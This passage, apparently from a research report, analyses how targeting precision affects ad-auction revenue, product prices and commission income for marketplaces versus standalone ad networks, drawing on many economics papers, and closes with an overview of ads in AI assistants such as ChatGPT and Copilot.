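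These figures are rough because ten simulated bidders stand in for thousands of real ones, and the dissertation gives no standard errors. The model's average top bid in broad campaigns is also about seven times the actual average. The model therefore probably overstates the income that would remain after a ban, so the thin-market effect may be even smaller than it appears.

Other estimates of what publishers would lose without cookies are similar. Dias de Sousa cites a 2019 Google experiment that disabled cookies for randomly chosen publishers and cut their auction income by 52%. Dias de Sousa also cites a study that finds prices 52% lower for users who had opted out of cookies, and another that estimates a 54% loss of publisher income. Johnson, in *The Impact of Privacy Policy on the Auction Market for Online Display Advertising*, noted that a tracking ban could make ad markets thicker.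 But according to Ada and colleagues, Johnson's estimates imply that stricter privacy rules would hurt both publishers and advertisers.

The Google figure probably overstates the loss from a ban that applied to everyone. Advertisers could move their money to publishers that still had cookies, and part of the 52% reflects that shift. People who opted out may be worth less to advertisers for other reasons, which weakens the comparison with them.

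Research on mobile ads is less favourable to precise targeting. According to Dias de Sousa, Rafieian and Yoganarasimhan (2021) found that more detailed targeting options do not always raise a platform's income. Ada and colleagues, citing an earlier version of that work, say that income is highest when bidders have an intermediate amount of information. If so, an ad-only firm would still want some precision. Almost none of the field evidence supports the result in Zhang and colleagues' model that the best level of precision is zero.

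### Why ad firms pay for targeting

*Value of Targeting* (Bhawalkar, Hummel and Vassilvitskii, 2018) describes managing targeting data as a multi-billion-dollar business. Firms spend this much partly because many buyers bid for ads. On the European exchange, an average of 58 different buyers won ads on each site every day, and revealing more information is often profitable in markets of that size.

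Better matches can also produce more clicks. *Competition and Specificity in Market Design* examines a platform that introduced geographic targeting in some areas and not others, depending on a cut-off in local characteristics. Advertisers used it to avoid low-quality ad space and moved into auctions with fewer bidders. The price per click fell, as the thin-market argument predicts, but users clicked more often, which more than made up for the lower price.

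Some ad firms gain more from extra clicks than others. In auctions that adjust bids for click-through rates, improving only the winning ad brings more clicks but lowers the price per click proportionally, so the firm's revenue stays the same. The firm gains if the runner-up's ad also becomes more relevant, if a minimum price per click applies, or if users who see better ads become more attentive to ads in general. Braun and Schwartz (2024) add that irrelevant ads can drive users away from a platform.

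Rivalry between ad firms is another reason to invest in targeting, because individual advertisers want it. Bhawalkar and colleagues consider an advertiser who values some users at v_H and others at v_L. The share of high-value users is π, and a signal identifies each user's type correctly with probability q. They show that the signal is worth at most

(v_H − v_L) π(1 − π)(2q − 1) × P,

where P is the probability that the highest rival bid falls between the advertiser's bids for a good signal and a bad one. If no rival bid falls there, the signal never changes who wins, and the advertiser has no use for it.

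In the auction with values of 1 and 0, an advertiser gains 0.25 per auction if it is the only one that knows the match. With five bidders who all know it, each gains only 0.03, and the ad firm gets most of the benefit. Each advertiser still wants the information, even if all of them together would gain little from it. Bhawalkar and colleagues show that advertisers can even be worse off than if the data had never been available.

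Now suppose two ad firms have two bidders each and both hide the match, each earning 0.50. If one firm starts to reveal the match, advertisers with limited budgets have a reason to switch to it. If all four bidders move there, it earns 0.69 and its rival earns nothing. The rival will probably then reveal the match too. If the bidders divide evenly again, each firm earns 0.25, half of what it earned at the start. Competition can thus push ad firms into targeting that lowers their income, which a monopolist would avoid.

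The strength of this pressure depends on how much advertisers value precision. Dias de Sousa cites a large experiment at Meta, which found that gaining a new customer would cost 37% more if advertisers couldn't use data from outside Meta's own sites and apps.

But some advertisers prefer to reach many people. In an example from the Keller Center's *Precision Paradox*, a broad campaign costs 1 cent per person and makes a profit of 4 cents per person. A campaign aimed at a twentieth as many people, at a slightly higher price, would need 81 cents of revenue per person to make the same total profit. This comparison somewhat understates the value of targeting because it ignores what the advertiser could do with the money it saved.

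### What changes when the firm also earns commission

If enough sellers compete for each shopper, a marketplace can raise its ad revenue through better targeting, just as an ad-only firm can, and its two kinds of income no longer conflict. If precision were also free, both firms would choose the same, maximum level of precision.

The conclusion that an integrated platform wants at least as much precision doesn't depend on ad revenue falling. The platform and its spun-off advertising arm would see the same change in ad revenue, but only the platform would also receive the change in commission, so it has the stronger reason to pay for precision as long as precision raises commission income. Suppose a better targeting system costs $100 a day and would bring in $80 in ad revenue and $30 in commission. The platform would buy it and the ad-only firm would not. The first premise of the argument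 affects how much the two firms differ, but which firm wants more precision depends on whether precision raises income from sales.

Extra clicks benefit both firms too, although on a marketplace some may replace clicks on ordinary search results. In that case, the platform gains only the advertising fee, because it would have earned the commission on the sale anyway.

Competition is a bigger problem for the argument. Zhang and colleagues' ad-only firm keeps the marketplace's shoppers and sellers, but a real standalone network has to attract both advertisers and publishers. Publishers that would lose half of their auction income without tracking are unlikely to choose a network that doesn't offer it. Sellers on a large marketplace may have fewer good alternatives, because the shoppers there are already looking for something to buy. An independent network could therefore want more precise targeting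 than a marketplace does, even with no income from sales.

The real case closest to an integrated platform in this literature is a large Asian app store. It earns most of its money from a share of transactions between users and apps, and also auctions one sponsored place in each set of search results. Rashid, Rafieian and Ghili (2026), in *Auctions Meet Bandits*, used its auction data to simulate how the store should score new ads, whose chance of leading to an install is still unknown. The most efficient starting assumption was an install rate of 0.2%, slightly above the rate for a typical new ad. Assuming a rate of 10% brought in the most ad revenue, about 32% more than the efficient assumption.

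The inflated score earns more because it often lifts a new ad into second place, close behind the leader, which raises the price the leader pays. The difference was largest for search terms where the top two ads were usually far apart, which are the thin markets in this setting. As in the two-seller model, a less accurate ranking can bring in more ad revenue when competition is weak, although the error here is about an ad's quality rather than a user's taste. The simulation leaves out the store's share of transactions. Inflated scores sometimes give the sponsored place to an app that fewer people install, so a store that counted the lost revenue would probably choose a figure below 10%.

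## What the platform knows and what it tells bidders

In the shoe example, perfect targeting cut ad revenue from $90 to $60 per thousand shoppers because each seller bid less for shoppers who preferred the other shoe. Suppose instead that the ad firm knows who runs on trails but does not let sellers base their bids on it. A click is still worth $3 on average to either seller, both still bid $0.90, and the ads still bring in $90. The firm can then break the tie by putting the trail shoe on top for trail runners and the road shoe on top for everyone else. A seller that raised its bid would win every shopper but pay exactly what the average one is worth, so neither gains by bidding more.

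Shoppers see the right shoe first, as they did with full disclosure, so a marketplace still collects the extra $13.50 in commission. The loss on ads disappears because disclosure to bidders caused it, rather than the knowledge itself.

Telling bidders nothing works this well here because the two sellers are equally strong. If one had a better margin, it would always bid more, and the firm would have to choose between the higher bid and the better match. Most of the research therefore studies policies that tell bidders some of what the firm knows.

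### Telling bidders only the group

Under partial disclosure, the firm sorts people into groups and tells bidders only which group a person belongs to. *Signaling Schemes for Revenue Maximization* (Emek, Feldman and colleagues, 2012) gives an example. Suppose there are ten advertisers and ten equally common types of user, and each advertiser values a different type at 1 and all others at 0. If the firm discloses nothing, every advertiser bids 0.10 and the firm earns 0.10. If it names the user's type, only one advertiser wants the user and the firm earns nothing. If it groups the types into pairs and names only the pair, two advertisers each see an even chance of a match, so both bid 0.50 and the firm earns 0.50.

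In *Targeting and Signaling in Ad Auctions* (2017), Badanidiyuru, Bhawalkar and Xu, two of whom worked at Google, point out that setting a different bid for each keyword is already a form of partial disclosure. They propose a rule that reveals everything when enough bidders are competing and otherwise groups users to create competition. They prove that, under mild assumptions, this rule earns at least a fixed fraction of the best possible income.

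Tian (2026) reports in *Optimal Information Disclosure in Classic Auctions Revisited* that Bergemann, Heumann and colleagues solved the case of bidders with independent values in 2022. They showed that the firm earns most by telling bidders their value when it is low and, when it is high, telling them only that it is high. The cutoff between low and high depends only on the number of bidders. *Two-Sided Plausibility Constraints in Persuasion* (2026) confirms that with two bidders, the firm does best by telling them nothing.

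In the earlier auction with three bidders and values of 1 and 0, the firm earned 0.50 whether it hid the match or revealed it. Under the optimal rule, the firm identifies a random half of a bidder's poor matches as poor and sends one common message for all other matches, good or poor. A bidder who gets the common message has a two-in-three chance of a good match, so it bids 0.67. At least two of the three bidders get this message 84% of the time, so the firm earns 0.56. With five or more bidders in this example, the optimal rule is to reveal every match.

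The firm can do even better if it coordinates what it tells different bidders. *Optimal Calibrated Signaling in Digital Auctions* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2025) studies messages that are accurate on average, so that ads with a stated 25% chance of a click get clicked 25% of the time. The most profitable messages always leave at least two bidders tied for first place. With the same three bidders, the firm could tell the truth whenever two or more are good matches. When only one is, it could tell that bidder and one other, picked at random, that each has a 50% chance of being a good match. Both would bid 0.50, and the firm would earn 0.69 on average.

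### An auction that keeps the segment private

*Designing Ad Auctions with Targeting Information* (Tunuguntla, Mela and Pratt, 2026) proposes a different auction, the Information-Bundling Position Auction. The publisher (the firm selling the ad space) sorts users into segments but does not tell advertisers which segment an arriving user belongs to. Each advertiser submits a separate bid for every segment, and the publisher prices combinations of segments.

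The first example has one advertiser and two equally common user segments, A and B. The advertiser's value for an ad is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 in each segment, and the two values are independent. If the publisher reveals the segment, its best minimum price is 0.50, which the advertiser accepts half of the time, so the publisher earns 0.25. If the publisher hides the segment, the ad is worth the average of the two values to the advertiser. The average is less often extreme than either value, so the publisher can predict it better. It charges 0.41, sells two-thirds of the time and earns about 0.27.

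A menu earns slightly more, about 0.275. The advertiser can pay 0.66 for the ad only if the user is in A, 0.66 only if the user is in B, or 0.43 whichever segment the user is in. An advertiser who values a user in A at 0.70 and one in B at 0.05 would refuse an unlabelled ad at 0.41, since it is worth only 0.375 on average, but would pay 0.66 for A alone. Hiding the segment accounts for roughly nine-tenths of the total improvement over full disclosure, and the menu accounts for the rest.

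Hiding the segment helps in this example because the advertiser's two values partly average out. This differs from the reason in the thin markets discussed earlier, because this example has no competition. If the advertiser always valued both segments equally, the platform would earn 0.25 whether it hid or revealed the segment.

With several advertisers, the publisher first estimates how each one's values are distributed. For every probability q of selling to an advertiser, it then works out the most it could earn from that advertiser and the menu that would earn it. The slope of this revenue curve is the advertiser's marginal revenue, the extra income from selling to it slightly more often. When a user arrives, the publisher finds, for each advertiser, the lowest q at which the menu would sell it this user's segment given its bids. A low q means a high marginal revenue. The publisher gives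 the ad place to the advertiser with the highest marginal revenue, adjusted for how often people click its ads. The winner pays according to the menu for the highest q at which it would still have won, much as the winner of a second-price auction pays the lowest bid that would have won.

The advertiser that values the user most does not always win. In one of the paper's examples, an advertiser that values segment A at 0.58 and segment B at 0.82 wins a user in segment A over an advertiser that values A at 0.70 and B at 0.20. This could be a drawback for a marketplace, because the seller that values a click most is often the most likely to make a sale.

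Tunuguntla and colleagues prove three results about income:

- The auction earns at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best possible auction would earn, provided that advertisers' values are independent of one another. This is a worst-case floor.
- It earns at least as much as any auction in which advertisers see a group and submit one bid for it.
- Income never falls when the publisher learns to distinguish finer segments, and never rises when it discloses finer ones.

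The last result holds because a publisher with finer segments can always treat two of them alike and sell exactly as it did before. A publisher that discloses less can likewise offer a longer menu, with an option for every combination of choices that advertisers would have made after learning more. The theorem is about finer segments rather than the accuracy β of a signal, but the same reasoning applies, since a firm with an accurate signal can always act as if it had a noisier one.

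### The simulated gains

The data come from a large retail media platform, which sells ads on a retailer's website. They cover 9.6 million auctions in one product category between May and July 2025, with 1,207 advertisers and 72 segments based on behaviour, demographics and device. The platform told advertisers the segment and ran the usual position auction. Tunuguntla and colleagues estimated the advertisers' values from their bids and then simulated 10 million auctions under different rules. The table compares the results with those of the usual auction under full disclosure.

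| Auction | What advertisers learn | Publisher revenue | Advertisers' profit | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual position auction | Nothing | +14% | −28% | −4% |
| Best auction with a single bid | Segment | +34% | +49% | +41% |
| Best auction with a single bid | Nothing | +63% | +69% | +66% |
| Information-Bundling Position Auction | Nothing | +91% | +62% | +79% |

Advertisers gain as well as the publisher mainly because the new auction sells 47% of ad places, compared with 21% under the usual one.

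Most of the 91% comes from better pricing and from hiding the segment, rather than from knowing the users. In an auction with a single bid, a publisher that tells advertisers nothing earns the same as one that knows nothing, so the 63% row also shows what the best auction would earn without any targeting data. Knowing the 72 segments raises that income by 17% if the publisher keeps them private and lowers it by 18% if it discloses them. In this simulation, whether a publisher wants more precision depends on whether it can keep what it learns private.

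A simulation like this can rank auction rules if advertisers have the estimated values and bid as the theory predicts, but it can't show how real advertisers would behave. The estimated values are also uncertain. Bids in the usual auction don't equal advertisers' values, so each bid gives only a range for the value. For the highest-placed ad, the top of that range is assumed to be twice the largest bid in the data.

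The more serious problem is that the estimates treat each segment separately and all advertisers in a segment as alike. They don't show whether an advertiser that values one segment highly also values the others highly, and the simulation appears to draw the values independently. With 72 unrelated values per advertiser, the advertisers' average values would be very similar and easy to price. Real advertisers with high margins probably value most segments more than their rivals do, in which case the platform would earn less from hiding the segment than the table suggests.

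The simulation also leaves out advertisers' budgets and competing publishers. If advertisers have a fixed amount to spend, one publisher's gain may come largely from other publishers, and their combined revenue would grow much less if they all adopted the auction. More ads might also put users off. Pratt works for the ad-technology firm Koddi, which has a commercial interest in better auctions.

### What privacy does to the comparison between the firms

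In the shoe example, a firm that knows the shoppers perfectly can now use that knowledge in three ways. The table shows the change in income per thousand shoppers compared with knowing nothing, if shoes stay at $120 and the commission is 15%.

| Use of the knowledge | Ad revenue | Commission | Integrated platform's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bids depend on it | −$30 | +$13.50 | −$16.50 |
| Bids do not depend on it, but the firm places the ads with it | $0 | +$13.50 | +$13.50 |
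| The firm also charges the better-matched seller the full value of the top place | +$30 | +$13.50 | +$43.50 |

If bids depend on what a standalone ad network knows about users, the network wants no precision. If bids don't depend on it, the network doesn't mind precision but has no reason to pay for it, while the integrated platform wants it at any commission rate. Keeping this knowledge from bidders can therefore be enough to widen the gap between the two firms. In the first numerical example from Zhang and colleagues' model, the platform charging a 15% commission chose no precision. If both sellers kept bidding as if for the average shopper, full precision would raise product prices and so lower ad revenue, but only by about 1%, and a commission of about 1% would make up for the loss.

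The gap narrows when the ad network can also charge for the better match. In the shoe example, the right shopper raises the top place's value to a seller from $90 to $120, and a firm that knew this could charge the full $120. A real firm would know the sellers' values only roughly and would get less. The Information-Bundling Position Auction is designed for this situation. With such an auction, a standalone network would want as much free precision as it could get, as the integrated platform would. The platform would still be willing to pay $13.50 more for precision than the network, so a difference remains when precision is expensive.

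### How close automated bidding comes

On large ad platforms, many advertisers now choose an audience, a budget and a goal, and the platform sets the bid for each ad, as *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes. An advertiser might never learn anything about the individuals who see its ads, which looks a lot like the platform keeping the segment private.

But the platform's knowledge still affects the bids. If a shoe seller is willing to pay $10 for a sale and the platform predicts a 10% chance that a user will buy, the automated bid is $1. For a user with a 5% chance, it is $0.50. The seller sees neither prediction, yet its bid falls for a shopper who is less likely to buy, as in Zhang and colleagues' model. Competition depends on whether the bid reflects the platform's knowledge, even if no one at the advertiser sees it.

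Badanidiyuru (2026), in *Model Monotonicity in Autobidding Auctions*, finds that in most of the cases studied, finer predictions can lower a platform's income under automated bidding. In one example, two advertisers compete in a second-price auction. Each wants as many sales as possible, but the first will pay an average of no more than 10 per sale and the second no more than 1. With finer predictions, one of four ads moves from the first advertiser to the second, although it was worth 0.50 to the first and only 0.30 to the second, and revenue falls by 6.2%.

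The exception is a first-price auction in which advertisers have a target cost per sale and no budget limit. They bid the full value of each user and pay what they bid, so the platform collects the whole gain from a better match, as in the last row of the shoe table. If advertisers also have budgets, finer predictions can lower revenue, by 16.8% in one example. These cases are constructed, so they show that losses are possible but not how common they are. The exception also depends on advertisers setting their targets at what a sale is worth to them, and an advertiser that noticed it was making no profit would presumably lower its target.

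Platforms have some of the parts needed for a more private auction. Tunuguntla and colleagues note that advertisers can already combine a basic bid with adjustments for device, demographics and behaviour, which amounts to a bid for each segment. Platforms still lack the pricing rule, which makes the fee for one segment depend on the bids for all of them. Advertisers would have to trust the publisher to apply that rule honestly, but they already trust platforms to calculate quality scores they can't check.

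A platform can also sell clicks at a fixed price and decide for itself whom to show the ads to. *Targeted Advertising Platforms* (Hoxha, 2026) models a platform on which merchants pool their customer data. Each merchant can keep its usual number of clicks for free, buy more at one price, or sell some at another. Better predictions let the platform deliver the usual clicks with fewer ads and sell the remaining space, so it gains from precision without telling merchants anything about individual customers. The closest real example Hoxha gives is Shopify Audiences, which merchants join voluntarily. Amazon uses the shopping data it collects to target ads for any merchant, while Google's Customer Match lets advertisers upload their own customer lists and does not pool them.

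Customer lists limit how much a platform can hide. Badanidiyuru and colleagues explain that in retargeting, the platform tells each bidder whether the user is on that bidder's list, because the advertiser is buying that service. Withholding information can also encourage advertisers to investigate for themselves. Tian shows that if bidders can pay to learn their own values, revealing the low values and grouping the high ones together is no longer always best. With three bidders and evenly spread values, the platform can earn more by splitting the high group further, which changes how much the bidders investigate. An ad network whose targeting relies on data that advertisers already have can therefore keep less from them than a firm that learns about users from its own service.

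## Whether precision raises prices and sales income

The argument that integration favours precision depends on income from sales, which is the number of visits multiplied by the purchases per visit, the price of each purchase and the commission rate. Better targeting could lead sellers to raise their prices, help more visitors find something to buy, or bring visitors back more often and lead them to buy more each time. In the two-seller model of Zhang and colleagues, most of the gain comes from higher prices, so the argument depends largely on whether real sellers would raise theirs.

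### Why a price cut can stop paying

Walmart Connect's *Dynamic Bidding* describes a system that raises or lowers an advertiser's bid per click in real time, depending on how likely the shopper is to buy. Saremi and Subramanian (2025), in *Automated Targeted Bidding for Sponsored Ads on E-Commerce Platforms*, analyze how such a system affects product prices. In their model, a marketplace sells one ad slot, and shoppers visit only the advertised product. Sellers set prices knowing that the platform will adjust their bids to each shopper. The platform's signal about the shopper's taste again has precision β.

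Suppose there are two sellers, and a shopper values a perfect match at $150 and the worst match at $50. The model's formulas then give these results, where r is the commission rate.

| | Untargeted ads | β = 0.4 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $75 | $100 | $100 |
| Shoppers who buy | 75% | 70% | 100% |
| Sales value per shopper | $56.25 | $70 | $100 |
| Ad revenue per shopper | $56.25(1 − r) | $30(1 − r) | $0 |

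When ads are untargeted, a seller that lowers its price wins more buyers among the random people who see its ad. With targeting, a price cut would attract extra buyers from people about halfway between the two products, but the rival already bids high to reach them. Each seller therefore keeps to its own half of the shoppers and charges the most that the least interested of them will pay. At a β of 0.4, the higher price deters more buyers than the better matching adds.

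Fully precise targeting raises sales value by 78%. But without a minimum price, the winning advertiser again gets the ad for free, so the marketplace earns more overall only if its commission is above 56%.

Better matching is worth more when there are more sellers. Suppose ten sellers offer products so specialised that no shopper would buy more than one of them at the going price. An untargeted ad shows one of the ten at random, while a perfectly targeted ad shows the right one, so sales rise tenfold with no change in price. By the formulas, the break-even commission is then 10%, or one divided by the number of sellers. This example probably overstates the benefit of targeting, because shoppers on a real marketplace type in a search term and also see unpaid results.

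Targeting can lower ad revenue even when there are many sellers. If product prices were fixed, targeting would raise ad revenue once there were enough sellers, much as Hummel and McAfee found for ordinary auctions. But Saremi and Subramanian show that sellers can avoid competing for the same shoppers by raising prices. In the $150 example with ten sellers and perfect precision, each seller charges $140 and appeals only to the tenth of shoppers who like its product best, so no rival bids for them. When β is at least 0.6 in this example, targeting lowers ad revenue however many sellers there are.

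The model also allows for shoppers who compare prices before deciding which seller to visit. If half of all shoppers do this and ads are untargeted, the two sellers keep undercutting each other, and their prices vary between about $21 and $75. With perfect targeting, the price returns to $100 because the ad shows each shopper the better match, so even those who compare prices have reason to click on it.

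### How an ad platform can raise prices elsewhere

Most sellers also sell outside the platform. Bergemann, Bonatti and Wu (2024), in *How Do Digital Advertising Auctions Impact Product Prices?*, study sellers who have their own shops and loyal customers. On the platform, the advertised seller can offer each shopper a personal price, but the shopper can look up the shop price and pay that instead. The shop price is therefore the most a seller can charge on the platform. A seller who raises it loses some loyal customers but can charge keen platform shoppers more.

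Bergemann and colleagues compare an auction with a managed campaign, in which sellers pay a fixed budget and the platform decides which product and price each shopper sees. They cite estimates that managed campaigns generate over 80% of digital advertising. In the most profitable version, the platform shows each shopper the seller they like best. If a rival cuts its shop price, the platform lowers the advertised price enough to keep the shopper.

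Suppose shoppers' values for each product are spread evenly from $0 to $100, production costs nothing, and half of all shoppers use the platform. The paper's equations then give these shop prices.

| How the platform sells the ad | Two sellers | Three sellers |
|---|---|---|
| No platform | $50 | $50 |
| Auction in which sellers can use all the data | $59 | $55 |
| Most profitable managed campaign | $73 | $77 |
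| Managed campaign that uses only shoppers' rankings of the sellers | $55 | $59 |
| Managed campaign that ignores shop prices | $59 | $43 |

Less precise data leads to lower prices. If the platform may use only a shopper's ranking of the sellers, not how much the shopper would pay, the price with two sellers falls from $73 to $55. Sales value on the platform falls from about $60 to $38 per shopper, partly because the platform can no longer offer discounts to people who value the product at less than the shop price. Some of the gain from precision therefore comes from personal prices, which Zhang and colleagues rule out. Bergemann and Bonatti (2022) note in *Data, Competition, and Digital Platforms* that personal prices are rare in practice, but that platforms can get a similar effect by showing keener shoppers more expensive versions.

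The platform in these models earns no commission, but it profits from higher product prices because sellers who expect to earn more will pay a larger advertising budget. The ad-only firm in Zhang and colleagues' model can't profit this way because its income depends on the losing bid. An ad-only firm that can charge sellers for their higher profits has much the same reason to want precision as a marketplace does. Bergemann and colleagues also show that replacing the budget with a modest fixed fee per sale would leave shop prices unchanged.

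In an example based on Bergemann and Bonatti's single-seller model, half of a seller's customers are keen and value each unit of quality at $3, while the rest value it at $2. A product of quality q costs q²/2 to make. With no platform, the seller offers a basic version at $2 and a premium one at $8. It can't charge more for the premium version because keen customers would buy the basic one instead. If half of all shoppers use a platform that can tell the two groups apart, the seller drops the basic version from its own shop and charges $9 for the premium one everywhere. Less keen shoppers on the platform can buy a mid-quality version for $4, exactly what it is worth to them.

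If prices stay fixed, more precise data benefits every shopper on the platform by improving the match. But prices rise as more people join, and Bergemann and Bonatti find that this leaves all shoppers worse off.

They also find that advertising budgets jump as soon as the platform knows even slightly more than shoppers do about which product suits them. Shoppers then trust the ad and don't look further, so a seller that refuses to pay loses all of them. Since a slight advantage is enough to cause the jump, the jump gives the platform no reason to keep improving its precision.

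### When sellers cut prices instead

The last row of the table shows that a managed campaign can also push prices down. If the platform does not react to shop prices, a seller can cut its shop price to win platform shoppers who slightly prefer a rival. With three sellers, more shoppers are close to switching, and the price falls to $43, below what sellers would charge without the platform. Bergemann and Bonatti find that prices also fall, both on and off the platform, when the platform shows free links to every seller's products and prices beside the ad.

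Precision might also lower prices by reducing the advertising cost of each sale. Yu (2024), in *The Welfare Effects of Sponsored Product Advertising*, finds that the top sponsored products on Amazon cost 16% more than unpaid results in similar positions. Yu estimates that sponsored products are often cheaper to supply, but that advertising costs cancel out this advantage. In the earlier shoe example, when nobody knows shoppers' tastes, the seller in the top place pays $0.90 a click and sells to 7.5% of those who click, so advertising costs $12 a pair. With perfect precision, it pays $0.60 a click and sells to 10%, so advertising costs $6 a pair. A seller that passes its advertising costs on to shoppers would then have reason to charge less.

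More precise targeting can raise or lower prices, even if the platform always acts in the shopper's interest. The effect depends mainly on how targeting changes the number of shoppers a price cut would win. If a platform knows nothing about tastes and recommends the cheapest product, sellers will undercut each other. Once the platform learns tastes, a small discount no longer wins over people who clearly prefer the other product, so prices rise. But if the platform used to show products at random and now recommends the best value for each person, a discount wins more recommendations than before, and prices may fall.

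### Evidence from marketplaces

Choi and Mela (2019), in *Monetizing Online Marketplaces*, used data from a Korean site for handmade goods to simulate different ways of ranking products. The site took a 13% commission on every sale and another 17% if the seller advertised the product. The table shows the simulated changes from the site's existing ranking.

| Ranking | Purchases | Average price paid | Platform's profit |
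|---|---|---|---|
| By how much shoppers like the product | +120% | −58% | −24% |
| By expected sales revenue | −2% | +207% | +149% |

Showing shoppers products they liked more than doubled purchases, but they bought much cheaper products, so commission income fell. A marketplace that earns a percentage of sales may therefore use what it knows about shoppers to show them more expensive products instead of better matches. Ranking products by revenue raised profits even though the site gave up its advertising fees.

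These figures are uncertain. The shopper model relies on 263 users and only 40 purchases from the main product feed. Every shopper also saw the same ranking, so the study tests the effect of knowing average tastes better, rather than individual tastes. Choi and Mela hold sellers' prices fixed, so their study can't show whether targeting would change them. They cite Dinerstein and colleagues, who found that price competition increased when shoppers were helped to choose a product first and then compare sellers' prices.

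Field experiments on whether ads increase total sales have had mixed results. For eight days, Kinshuk Jerath, Vibhanshu Abhishek and Siddhartha Sharma varied the position and number of ads shown to about 1.2 million users of Flipkart, an Indian marketplace. According to Columbia Business School, ads increased total sales of clothing but made no difference to those of electronics. Moshary blocked sponsored search ads for 3% of visitors to another e-commerce site and found that the ads reduced total transactions. The ads were still profitable because ad revenue more than made up for the lost commission.

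Neither experiment changed how much the platform knew about its shoppers, but the Flipkart results suggest that this knowledge matters. Jerath's explanation is that the platform could already identify suitable electronics from features such as screen size. The best products ranked high without advertising, so the ads were mostly for less relevant ones. In clothing, sellers often spotted new trends before the platform did, and their ads showed shoppers products they wanted. If the platform learned to predict tastes in clothing better, it might sell more clothes through unpaid results, and sellers would have less reason to advertise. This is a separate way that precision could reduce ad revenue while increasing sales.

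A marketplace can also learn from sellers' ad bids. In *Designing an Online Retail Marketplace*, Long, Jerath and Sarvary model sellers who know things about their products that the platform doesn't. Their bids reveal some of this information, which the platform combines with its data on shoppers to improve the unpaid results. But a high bid then helps a seller in both the paid and unpaid results, so sellers compete harder in the auction and fewer want to join. The platform may have to lower its commission to attract them, and under some conditions it earns all of its income from ads. Better matching can therefore increase sales while reducing the share of each sale that the marketplace keeps.

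Yu finds that advertising and commission income partly substitute for each other on Amazon. In simulations, replacing all sponsored products with unpaid results while keeping the commission rate fixed increases commission income but cuts Amazon's total revenue by 14.8%. Amazon's best response would be to raise its commission by 4.7 percentage points. Removing the ads would benefit consumers at the old commission rate but harm them at the new one. This supports the earlier objection to Zhang and colleagues' assumption that commission stays the same after a separation.

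There is much less evidence on whether precision leads to larger baskets or repeat visits. The Flipkart experiment was too short to measure loyalty, and Choi and Mela take the number of visits as given. Repeat visits would be worth more to a marketplace than to an ad-only firm. In the shoe example, letting bids depend on perfect knowledge reduces the marketplace's income per thousand shoppers from $319.50 to $303, a loss that about 5% more visits would offset. The ad-only firm loses a third of its income, so it would need 50% more visits. But shoppers might visit less often if sellers responded to targeting by raising prices.

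### Ad networks that charge per purchase

A standalone network that charges advertisers only when someone buys also has an interest in sales. Whether it behaves like a marketplace depends on how it sets the fee.

Suppose the network in the shoe example takes a 10% commission, or $12, on every pair sold through its ads. With no information, its ads sell 12.75 pairs per thousand shoppers, and it earns $153. With perfect precision, they sell 13.5 pairs, and it earns $162. The network now wants precision for the same reason a marketplace does, and it would also gain if sellers raised their prices.

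The result is different if an auction sets the fee. The network ranks each ad by its bid per purchase multiplied by the chance of a purchase, and the winner pays just enough to keep its place. With no information, the winner sells 7.5 pairs and pays $12 for each, so the network earns $90. With perfect precision, the winner sells ten pairs and pays $6 for each, so the network earns $60. Although the network is paid only when someone buys, it earns the same amounts as when sellers paid per click, because the runner-up's bid still determines how much the winner pays.

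Saremi and Subramanian likewise find that charging per purchase brings in the same income as charging per click when ads are untargeted and the ranking accounts for purchase rates. If the ranking used bids alone, a seller with a higher price could bid more per sale. In their model, both sellers would then raise their prices to the value of a perfect match, and almost nobody would buy.

Many large platforms combine the two methods. *Optimized Cost Per Click in Online Advertising* (2024) describes a system in which advertisers bid for purchases or other actions but still pay for each click. It lists Google, Meta, TikTok and Taobao among the platforms using this approach and its pay-per-view equivalent. If the platform overestimates the chance of a purchase, the advertiser pays too much. A network that charges only for purchases would bear that loss itself, so it would have more reason to predict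 accurately, even when an auction sets the fee.

Some advertising fees already look like commissions. eBay defines its ad rate as a percentage of the total sale amount, including shipping and taxes, according to Value Added Resource's *eBay Introduces Dynamic Ad Rate For Promoted Listings Standard*. Sellers can fix the rate or let it follow eBay's daily suggestions. The Korean site's 17% advertising fee worked similarly. Choi and Mela estimate that sellers there lost 4% of the price on each advertised sale after paying their costs and both fees. Sellers may have advertised anyway because people who clicked could later buy from them elsewhere. In the simulations, replacing the 17% fee with $0.35 per click raised the platform's profit by 156%.

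Choi and Mela also simulated a click auction with no commission, which raised profit by 177%. Profit rose by 181% when they combined a click auction for the top five places with a 13% commission and ranked everything else by expected revenue. On this site, at least, a well-designed auction alone could earn nearly as much profit as a mix of ads and commission.

Even with a percentage fee, a network's interests differ from a marketplace's. The marketplace earns no extra commission by showing an ad to someone who was about to buy the shoes anyway, but the network earns its $12 as long as its ad gets the credit. The network may therefore invest heavily in predicting who is about to buy, even if this doesn't improve the match. An assistant that charged a fee only on purchases made through its own links would have the same incentive.

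## How AI assistants earn money and what they know about users

Several AI assistants now show ads, and several let users buy things. A few do both, as an integrated platform does, but an assistant that offers a checkout does not necessarily charge for it.

### Which assistants carry ads

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) compared the companies' official documents as of May 2026. Three companies sold ads alongside AI answers. OpenAI places them below ChatGPT's responses. Microsoft places them below Copilot's, with a line explaining how the ad relates to the conversation. Google places them above, below and, in some countries, inside AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. Google said in January that it had no current plans for ads in Gemini, its separate chatbot, according to Fortune (2026), and Qiu and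 Mei found no official description of ads there in May.

Meta's assistant has a shopping mode, but Meta had not disclosed any paid placements in the assistant's answers. However, Meta says it may use people's conversations with its AI to choose ads on its other services.

Perplexity, an AI search company, lets US users buy products in its app and says that advertisers can't pay to have their products included. It has dropped advertising altogether, according to *LLM Ads Explained* (2026). Anthropic has promised to keep its assistant, Claude, free of ads.

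Amazon has built a shopping assistant, and it also buys and sells ads in ChatGPT. *Amazon Owns the Buyer, OpenAI Owns the Moment* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Amazon was the top retail advertiser in ChatGPT during the spring and summer. In September, Amazon began selling ChatGPT placements to selected US advertisers through its own ad-buying platform, though OpenAI still decides which ads appear.

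### What advertisers pay ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT ads in the US on February 9, 2026. At first, advertisers had to commit at least $200,000 and paid about $60 per thousand views, more than three times the usual rate on Meta's services, according to PPC Land (2026). By mid-April, some were paying as little as $25 per thousand views. On May 5, OpenAI began opening a self-service tool with no minimum spend to US businesses and introduced payment by the click (OpenAI, *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026).

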